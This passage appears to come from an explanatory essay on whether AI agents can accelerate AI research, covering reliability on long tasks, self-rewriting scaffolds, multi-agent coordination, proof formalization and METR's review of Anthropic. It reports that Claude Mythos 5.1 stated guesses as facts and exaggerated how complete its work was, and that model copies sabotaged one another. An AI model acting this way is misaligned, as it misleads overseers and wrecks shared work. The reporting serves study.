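This objection doesn't apply to the estimated shortfall of a factor of five to ten, because the capability scale cancels out of the complete loop. But the estimate doesn't show how long the loop would take to become strong enough to sustain itself. In the calculation based on spending, the loop becomes five times stronger if AI labour's share of research spending rises from 10% to 50%, even if each copy of a model is no more useful than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a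 hundredfold in six months. That share may have started from a tiny base, but because such shares can change so quickly, a fivefold shortfall is weak evidence about the next few years. It is better evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself when Naam wrote.

### Research done mostly by AI

Past data show the ratio of λ to β, but not λ itself. This hardly matters for human research, because staff numbers rarely more than tripled in a year. It matters more if research effort suddenly rises a hundredfold. Progress would then speed up tenfold if λ is 0.5 but only two and a half times if λ is 0.2, even if the ratio of λ to β is the same.

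The value of λ might also differ for AI. Human researchers try different ideas because their training and habits differ, whereas a thousand copies of one model may keep proposing the same few. The copies may also share results faster than people do. A century of data on human laboratories would not show which effect is larger.

The record also contains no period in which research labour grew rapidly while compute stayed constant. Tadepalli points out that his growth rates come from years in which compute was growing too, so an estimate of the return to labour can include some of the return to compute. No past researcher had far better judgement than the best people in the field, so the data can't be used to measure what such judgement would add.

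Companies could fill some of these gaps deliberately. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress. Because this would be expensive, they suggest two cheaper alternatives. Companies could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

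## Experiments with individual agents

In an experiment with a single AI agent, researchers can change only the model or only its budget and see how much more the agent achieves, which they can't do with the record of past research.

### Small gains in reliability

Suppose every step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ, and an agent has an even chance of completing

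number of steps = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. With 99.5% accuracy, the length is 138 steps, and with 99.9% it is 693. The last agent is less than one percentage point more accurate than the first but can complete tasks ten times as long. For a 90% chance of success, the lengths fall to about 10, 21 and 105 steps, but the last is still ten times the first.

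Accuracy can therefore flatten while task length grows exponentially. If the length doubles every year from 69 steps, accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5%, then 99.75%, then 99.875%. But the formula doesn't show how hard each halving of the error rate is. If every halving took ten times as much compute as the one before, returns to compute would diminish even when measured by task length.

### Errors that lead to more errors

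Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how well language models carry out a long task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the two smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. But even for the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99%, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, with no sign of diminishing returns to size, although the researchers tested at most four sizes from any one family.

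Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, contrary to the simple formula. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see. When they made every earlier answer correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy fell. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy when the record was long but correct, but they too made more mistakes when it contained their own earlier mistakes.

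Reasoning before each answer removed this effect. Qwen3 models that worked through intermediate steps were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. This may be because they worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers.

The task is simpler than most real work, where an agent can choose among many actions and often undo a mistake. The experiment shows that a model can fail at a long task it understands, so failure on long tasks doesn't prove that a model can't reason. But this doesn't mean that language models will always fail at longer tasks.

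### Catching errors

An agent that corrects its mistakes can complete much longer tasks than its accuracy on each step suggests. If it makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the length of task it can manage rises from 69 steps to 693.

Voting can also lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. If three independent attempts at a step are each right 99% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, which allows about 2,300 steps at a 50% success rate. Tripling the number of attempts thus lets the agent complete tasks about 34 times as long. But voting can't remove an error that most of the attempts share, and Sinha and colleagues found that majority votes lengthened tasks only slightly.

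Later work has had more success by checking small pieces. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model compute MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 interdependent tool calls. The model's arithmetic became reliable when it repeated each basic operation and took the most common answer. *LEAD* (2026) concludes that larger models make fewer errors per step but still need long tasks divided into parts to perform stably. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task by dividing it into parts and using local error checks and voting. A system must let through fewer than 0.7 errors per million steps to have an even chance of completing a task that long.

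More capable models don't necessarily correct a larger share of their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5, which was right 66% of the time, corrected 26.8% of its errors without outside help. The strongest model was right 94% of the time but corrected only 16.7% of its errors, probably because they were harder to spot. After corrections, it was right about 95% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right about 75% of the time. These are old models, and a coding agent that can run tests has better ways to find its mistakes.

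### More time for the same model

Developers can also give an unchanged model more inference compute, most simply by letting it reason for longer. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to add many numbers in a single turn, none that answered directly could handle more than six. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176, each with at least 80% accuracy. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's result would imply 99.99% accuracy per step and Claude's 99.95%. Sums are an easy case, though, because a model can add the numbers in any order.

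Research tasks give an agent more ways to use extra time. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error as fast as possible. One version counts training steps instead of seconds. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, reports 153 runs on this version by agents based on 18 models. Each agent had eight powerful chips and no internet access. The agents started from a method that took 3,290 steps, while the best human entry took 2,600.

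The table shows how many steps some of the agents removed on their first day and afterwards. The last column divides the number of steps removed later by the number of times the running time doubled after the first day.

| Model | Length of run | Saved on day one | Saved later | Saved later, per doubling of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 8.7 days | 280 | 284 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 days | 245 | 125 | 81 |
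| Kimi K3 | 3.6 days | 165 | 195 | 106 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 days | 130 | 118 | 45 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3.7 days | 50 | 8 | 4 |

Returns to time diminished for all five models. Claude Fable 5 needed more than a week to save as much again as it had on its first day. But only Muse Spark 1.1 came close to a plateau, so a better model started faster and kept improving for longer. The figures are noisy, since two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day. Prime Intellect also continued only the most promising runs.

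Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record. Most models found similar ideas, but the stronger ones did better by testing them more carefully. They repeated borderline experiments, removed changes that had stopped helping, and retried ideas that had failed under an earlier version of the method. Weaker models often rejected a good idea after one unlucky run or a bug of their own. No agent invented a fundamentally new method.

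### METR's expenditure horizon

METR (2026) measured agents' expenditure horizon, the budget up to which an agent achieves more than people would for the same money. It used the original version of the speedrun, which is scored by training time. To estimate the returns to human work, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods suggested that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This cost stayed about the same while contributors cut training time from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's equation, that would put β, the rate at which ideas become harder to find, near zero. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of human effort are rough.

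METR then gave six agents up to $10,000 each and had them start from the March 2026 record. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four agents had expenditure horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest improvement, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. At METR's estimated rate, people would have achieved 4% for $10,000.

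The newer models' gains were roughly log-linear, meaning each doubling of spending brought a similar improvement. On a chart with linear axes, such a curve rises steeply and then looks nearly flat, even though it has no upper limit.

The comparison puts agents at a disadvantage, because it counts the cost of their experiments, 70–90% of the total in most runs, but leaves out what people spent on computing. This matters less than it seems to. Even if Claude Opus 4.8 had achieved its 1.5% for nothing, people could have matched it for $3,750. The assumed cost of human progress matters much more:

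| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He rejected some as too closely fitted to the contest's target. The ones he would have accepted accounted for about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's improvement and half of GPT-5.5's. The test also leaves out people working with an agent, who might do better than people or agents alone.

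### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolding

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory. A coding agent can rewrite its own scaffold, which allows a simple form of recursive self-improvement without training a new model.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has it change its own code, tests the result and adds working versions to the archive. Because older versions stay there, it can return to one that looked unpromising at first. Over 80 rounds, with the same underlying model, the best agent's score on a benchmark of software bugs rose from 20% to 50%.

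The gain is large, but the first agent had only basic tools for running commands and editing files. Many early improvements added features that human designers already used, such as better editing tools and a way to compare several solutions. Eighty rounds were too few to show whether such gains run out quickly, as Ord expects.

A rising score also doesn't prove that an agent has become better at improving itself. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving agents, separates the system that does the tasks from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes. A fixed improver can produce better agents for many rounds, just as natural selection produced larger brains. The feedback loop strengthens only if the improver gets better too. Researchers could test this by giving an early and a late improver the same starting agent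 and budget, then comparing the agents they produce.

Prime Intellect's runs include a small comparison of scaffolds and models. Kimi K3 ran in two scaffolds, one of which let it build its own library of research tools. After a day, the results differed by 10 steps, well within the noise. Replacing the older Kimi K2.7 with Kimi K3 in the same scaffold improved the result by 105 steps. On this task, at least, upgrading the model helped much more than changing the scaffold.

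### Making training code faster

Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

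This is a good comparison between models because the task and starting code were the same. The choice of scale matters here too. If the original code took 100 minutes, Claude Opus 4 would cut that to about 33 minutes and Claude Mythos Preview to about 2. The speed-up grew 17-fold, but Opus 4 had already saved about 67 minutes, so Mythos Preview could save only about 31 more.

A 52-fold speed-up on this test doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. As Anthropic acknowledges, the size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. In METR's experiment, where people had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than two, the best agent improved on that by only 1.5%. The models and tasks differed, but much of the contrast is probably because the human contestants had left little room for improvement. Large companies have also optimized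 their training code, so METR's test is closer to their situation.

These tests are also becoming too easy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that recent models have passed the highest human baselines on many of the company's automated tests of AI research. Anthropic therefore didn't run them on the new model.

### Choosing the next step

Research also requires deciding what to try next. To test how well Claude models do this, Anthropic picked 129 moments from its researchers' work with Claude from January to March 2026, each one a point where the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5,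 the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

The rise suggests that newer models make better research decisions, but it doesn't show that they make better decisions than Anthropic's staff, because the company chose moments when the staff had done badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If Claude Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time when the staff choose badly and 20% when they choose well, it would beat them overall only if they chose badly more than two-thirds of the time. The judge was also a Claude model and may have preferred suggestions that resembled its own.

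### Trials with software developers

Other experiments measure how AI affects the speed of people's work. In 2025 METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on only some of their tasks. They took 19% longer when they could use it. The trial tested tools from early 2025 on developers who knew their software well, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

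By contrast, METR's follow-up, *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, says that newer models appear to speed developers up materially, but that METR's trial can no longer measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they didn't want to do that work without AI. For example, if AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves a quarter of the developer's time. But if the developer withholds all the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will find no benefit.

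Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time each task takes no longer measures their output. A developer who works on three tasks in parallel and finishes them all in three hours is more productive than one who does them one at a time in two hours each, even though each task took longer. METR is therefore looking at other methods, such as analysing the logs of coding agents.

### What clear-cut tasks leave out

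Most of these experiments have a goal that a computer can check, such as a correct sum or a shorter training time. Work that passes an automatic check is often not good enough to use in practice. METR found that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

Longer tasks don't necessarily solve this problem. *EdgeBench* (2026) has 134 tasks that give agents at least 12 hours each and would take human experts an average of 57 hours. But each task provides plenty of feedback, so agents can improve as they work. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, the model did especially well on a version of the speedrun, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. But it performed below expert level on open-ended research and on judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model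 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks.

Anthropic saw similar weaknesses when its staff used the model. Claude Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was or failed to check important claims. It also sometimes kept repeating an action that wasn't working. These habits do less damage in a speedrun than in open-ended research, because timing a run exposes a false claim of progress within minutes. A false claim in open-ended research may misdirect weeks of later work.

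Anthropic argues that judgement may matter less than people think, because most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is plausible when trials are cheap, as in the speedrun, where each takes less than two minutes. But METR notes that researchers may need millions of dollars' worth of compute to learn how a new training method performs in a leading model. An agent that finds one good idea in every 35 attempts, as Karpathy's did, would be useful in the speedrun but prohibitively expensive for testing methods on leading models.

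## Coordination and communication costs among agents

The agents in the speedruns worked alone, but a developer with enough compute can run many agents at once. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if recent growth in chips, spending and efficiency continued for ten years, developers could run about ten billion AI systems for every one they run today. They consider large groups of agents one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. How much the extra agents would add depends on coordination costs, meaning the time and compute agents use to divide their work, communicate and combine the results, and the errors they make in doing so.

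### Why a hundred agents may not do a hundred times the work

A team of n agents contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so ten agents form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. If every pair has to exchange information, a team that grows tenfold needs about a hundred times as much communication.

Even agents that never communicate may have to wait for one another, because some steps can't begin until others are finished. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl described how this limits computers with many processors. If a fraction s of a job is sequential and n workers share the rest equally, then

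speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

When 5% of a job must be done in sequence, a hundred agents finish it 16.8 times as fast as one agent, and no number of agents can finish it more than 20 times as fast.

Neil Gunther, who studied the capacity of computer systems, added a cost for every pair of workers that has to stay consistent with each other. In his universal scalability law,

output = n ÷ (1 + s(n − 1) + c × n(n − 1))

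where a single agent's output is 1 and c is the cost of communication. If c is zero, this is Amdahl's law. If c is above zero, output peaks when n = √((1 − s)/c) and then falls. With s at 0.05 and c at 0.0005, the peak comes at √1,900, or about 44 agents, which together do 10.7 times the work of one.

| Agents | Pairs | Amdahl's law | Gunther's law | Square root (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 3.2 |
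| 44 | 946 | 14.0 | 10.7 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 19.6 | 1.8 | 31.6 |

The last column shows how growth models treat duplicated effort when λ is 0.5. Its value is close to that of Gunther's law at a hundred agents but 17 times higher at a thousand. Growth models with a constant λ don't allow for extra researchers reducing total output.

Agents that spend no time communicating can still waste effort by duplicating one another's work. If a hundred agents each choose at random from a hundred equally promising ideas, they will try only about 63 different ones. They could avoid repeats by telling one another what they have chosen, but exchanging those messages would take time.

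In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A new copy of an AI model can already program, so it needs less training, but it still needs information about what the other agents have done.

A manager can avoid the decline in Gunther's law by dividing a team that has grown too large. In the example, 88 agents on one project do 9.6 times the work of a single agent, while two teams of 44 on separate projects together do 21.5 times as much as a single agent. Dividing a team doesn't help if everything depends on one project. The economist Ronald Coase made a similar argument about firms in 1937, saying that a firm grows until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as buying the same thing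 on the market. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares teams of agents with firms and suggests judging a larger team by what its last agent adds.

Both laws describe a job of fixed size. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, in which the sequential part may be a smaller share of the work. A thousand agents might be useful for rewriting an operating system even if they were no help in fixing one bug.

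### Teams with the same budget as one agent

Many comparisons of teams with single agents gave them different instructions, tools or amounts of compute. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, kept these the same across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

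- Independent: the agents don't communicate, and a final step joins their answers together.
- Centralized: a lead agent divides the task and checks the others' work.
- Decentralized: all the agents discuss the task with one another.
- Hybrid: a lead agent directs the others, which can also talk among themselves.

Each team had the same total step limit as the single agent, so each member could take fewer steps. The table shows how the average scores of the best and worst kinds of team differed from the single agent's.

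| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

The financial tasks required information from several sources, so agents could search for different parts at the same time. A single agent searched for one part at a time and covered too little. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only a third agent's work was necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

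Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Part of this pattern arises because scores can't exceed 100%, but that doesn't explain why some teams did worse than one agent. There were also exceptions, such as the office tasks, where single agents scored 63% and decentralized teams did slightly better. Kim and colleagues' statistical model accounts for only about 37% of the variation in scores, so 45% is a rough guide for the models they tested, not a general threshold. The statistical model was more reliable for predicting which team structure would do best, and its predictions were correct in 87% of held-out cases.

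Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for centralized teams. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. The failure rate rose much less, to about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's, though it varied widely by task. On planning tasks, independent teams failed 83% of the time, compared with 43% for single agents. On financial tasks, centralized teams failed 37% of the time, compared with 65% for single agents. Independent teams also had an unusual handicap, because the final step combined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. Independent attempts can do much better when there is a good way to pick the best answer.

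Checking and discussion added coordination overhead. Relative to a single agent, Kim and colleagues put it at 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralized ones, 285% for centralized ones and 515% for hybrids.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) identified 14 kinds of failure in records of LLM agents working in teams. People who classified the same records largely agreed (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). The failures came from badly specified tasks and roles, agents ignoring or misunderstanding one another, and poor checking of results. Only the failures between agents are purely a cost of teamwork, since a single agent can also misread its task or fail to check its answer.

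Kim and colleagues fixed the budget, which let them test whether a team uses compute better than a single agent. But if an AI company's systems come to cost half as much to run, the company can double the number of agents without giving each one less time, and the study doesn't show what happens in that case.

### Larger teams with more compute

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) had several copies of a model try to solve the same problem, either separately or with a shared folder for notes and results. Total compute grew with the number of agents. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, teams of communicating agents succeeded as often as groups of independent agents four times their size, and their advantage grew with team size. No group solved more than 8% of the tasks.

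This doesn't mean ten communicating agents do forty times the work of one, because repeated independent attempts at the same problem bring steeply diminishing returns. Communication slowed that decline, since one agent's breakthrough gave the others a better place to start. In a contest to write the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents working together reached 1,957 bytes, while the best of four independent agents reached 3,160. The best human entry was 2,461 bytes.

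Park and colleagues also found that independent agents can do better when compute is limited or progress is hard to measure. This helps reconcile their results with those of Kim and colleagues, whose teams shared one agent's budget and used some of it on every discussion.

More agents can use more compute without achieving more. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications, and each agent used the fewest tokens (pieces of text) in teams of about eight. Tokens per agent fall at first because each agent does a smaller part of the job, so eight is not necessarily the best team size. If the job itself takes a fixed number of tokens and every pair of agents adds a fixed number more, then a minimum at eight agents implies that coordination already accounts for 47% of all the tokens a team of that size uses.

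Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview looked for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. The agents used a shared forum, reviewed one another's findings, and submitted them to a separate agent for a final decision. This team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of its flaws were in parts of the programs that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the parts that both groups searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups, so the two methods together found more than either did alone.

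Searching for flaws is easy to divide among agents, because one that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the others' work. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, where changes to one part could break another. As the groups grew, a smaller share of the agents' proposed changes was added to the shared code. A group of 80 Claude Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes, but most were never added, often because they conflicted with one another. Groups of Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes added, but mainly by avoiding editing the same files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents edited the same files and still got most of their changes added.

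All the games were bad, whichever model built them. The experiment therefore shows that newer models were better at combining their work, but it doesn't show that larger teams built better games. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

A shared resource can also become congested. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they flooded the system with automatic requests. In one run, it accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests. More agents would only have lengthened the queue, much as Gunther's law predicts for teams that have grown past their most productive size.

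Better tools can reduce coordination overhead. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compared two versions of the coding company Cursor's system for running large teams of agents by having each rebuild the SQLite database. The newer version achieved similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Cursor was testing its own system, but the result suggests that the c in Gunther's law depends on how developers organize the agents as well as on how many there are.

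### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

The clearest successes of large teams in 2026 came from formalization, which means rewriting a mathematical proof so that a computer can check every step. In August, dozens of Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the work took 11 days and about six billion output tokens. The finished proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

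The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that these attempts also duplicated work. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved the work to a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a map of every statement and the smaller statements it depends on. There, an agent could look up which statements still needed a proof and search descriptions of those that other agents had already proved.

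Prove2Me also stored statements separately from their proofs, which removed much of the waiting. An agent could use a statement before anyone had proved it, and another agent could prove it later. In Amdahl's terms, this allowed work that would have been sequential to be done in parallel. By the ninth day, for example, the agents had finished all sixteen steps of one part of the argument, although a result those steps depended on was still unproved.

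This method is risky, because a false statement can make everything built on it worthless. Agents therefore usually checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma that passed one agent's review on the last day. Before anyone had relied on the lemma, another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about. Once a proof existed, the proof assistant Lean checked it automatically, so the agents didn't have to trust one another's proofs.

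In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described a second run with 1,000 agents. One agent led and 999 helped, with no researcher directing them and without Prove2Me. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

A thousand agents couldn't all discuss the work together, and the lead agent couldn't supervise each one closely. Spending one minute on each would have taken it almost 17 hours. Instead, the agents claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work in a database. Each agent also had its own virtual machine. When about 100 agents had shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

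The second team was about nine times as fast, but the speedup doesn't measure the benefit of more agents. The second team also used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. If the first team had 50 agents (Anthropic says only "dozens"), the second had twenty times as many and, even with these advantages, used about twice as many agent-hours. The second run shows that a thousand agents can complete a project together, but a smaller team with the same model and starting material might have been nearly as fast.

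In October, the AI company Axiom Math completed a larger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of checked code in 24 days. The work exposed 34 significant departures from the published arguments that had to be resolved, and produced a new theorem.

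People did more of the organizing in this project. The project site, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors and shows the plan they gave the agents at the start. According to the Chinese news article *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (Huxiu, 2026), the system divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

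In both projects, mathematicians had found the main route to the proof before the agents began, so much of the work that is hardest to divide, finding a route that works, was already done. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that the Fermat result shows what formalization can now do but offers no new insight into mathematics.

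Software has some of the same advantages. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for about $20,000. It can compile Linux, which is a demanding automatic test. But not all research divides this well. An agent can't assume the result of a training experiment the way it can assume a lemma, because nobody knows the result in advance.

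### Cheap copies and shared blind spots

AI agents have advantages over people as team members. A company can start a thousand copies without recruiting or training each one, and each copy can read a project's records far faster than a person can. The copies also have no careers or salaries to compete over.

However, copies of the same model don't automatically cooperate. Anthropic had three copies convert the same program into three different languages without telling them about one another. Each copy assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they sabotaged one another's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, but in most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or not at all. The copies fought because their instructions contradicted one another, a mistake a large organization can easily make.

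Copies also have to exchange information through messages, which can leave out the facts that matter. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. Facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent each favoured the right one. Claude Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could understand the evidence, but most groups failed to pool it. Human groups often make the same mistake.

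Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program and ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another. If copies choose research ideas this way, a hundred of them picking from a hundred ideas will try far fewer than the 63 expected if each picked at random.

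Shared blind spots also make copies less useful for checking one another. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of errors. If two reviewers make their mistakes independently, both miss only 1%. But if 8% of errors are of a kind that no copy of the model can detect, a second copy reduces the share of missed errors only from 10% to about 8%, and more copies can't lower it below 8%. Copies don't always share their errors, though. In the Fermat project, one agent caught another's false lemma by using a different method. Developers could make such catches more likely by requiring different methods or by using models from different companies.

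When copies can't check one another reliably, something else has to check their work, and that checking can become the new bottleneck. Suppose an agent takes ten hours to produce a result and a person takes half an hour to check it. One person can then keep up with 20 agents, but with more than 20, unchecked work piles up. Lean removes this limit in mathematics because computers can use it to check many proofs at once. In open-ended research, checking a claim may require another experiment, so the effort of verification could cancel much of the savings from using copies.

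### Whether abler agents need teams

A more capable agent can do alone what previously took a team, without having to explain its work to other agents. Kim and colleagues' results suggest this, since teams helped least where single agents already did well. In *Building multi-agent systems*, Anthropic warns that developers often use teams where a single agent would do better, though it expects this to change as models improve.

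But more capable agents also seem to make larger teams workable. Newer models combined more of their code in the game experiment and shared more of what they knew in the group decisions. A better model can do alone what used to take ten agents, and can also make it possible to use a thousand agents on a project that no team could manage before. Coase's reasoning suggests that the best team size could grow or shrink, depending on whether models improve faster at coordinating or at working alone.

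Reducing coordination overhead has a limited effect by itself. If better models cut c in the example from 0.0005 to 0.000125, the best team size rises from 44 to 87 agents, but the team's peak output rises only from 10.7 to 14 times that of one agent. Even with no communication overhead, the 5% of work that is sequential would keep output below 20 times that of one agent. To exceed that limit, agents would have to divide the sequential work, as Prove2Me did by separating statements from proofs, or do the sequential steps faster.

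In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) may therefore be right to doubt that large numbers of agents will bring dramatic gains in capability, at least on projects that are hard to divide. His doubts are less convincing for work like the Fermat proof, where the parts are separate and easy to check. AI research contains both kinds of work. No published experiment has measured how its overall pace changes when a company goes from ten agents to a hundred and then a thousand with the same model and the same compute for experiments.

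## Evidence from inside AI companies

AI companies can observe the whole feedback loop, from the day a new model reaches their staff to its successor's test scores, but publish only part of what they see. METR has had the closest outside look so far. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI had become the main reason.

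### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and did the work of about two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

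The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR had scores for both public and unreleased models, but did not ask to test the unreleased ones itself. It could place an unreleased model on the timeline by the date when most employees got access to it (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). This matters because a model can be helping to build its successor long before the public hears of it.

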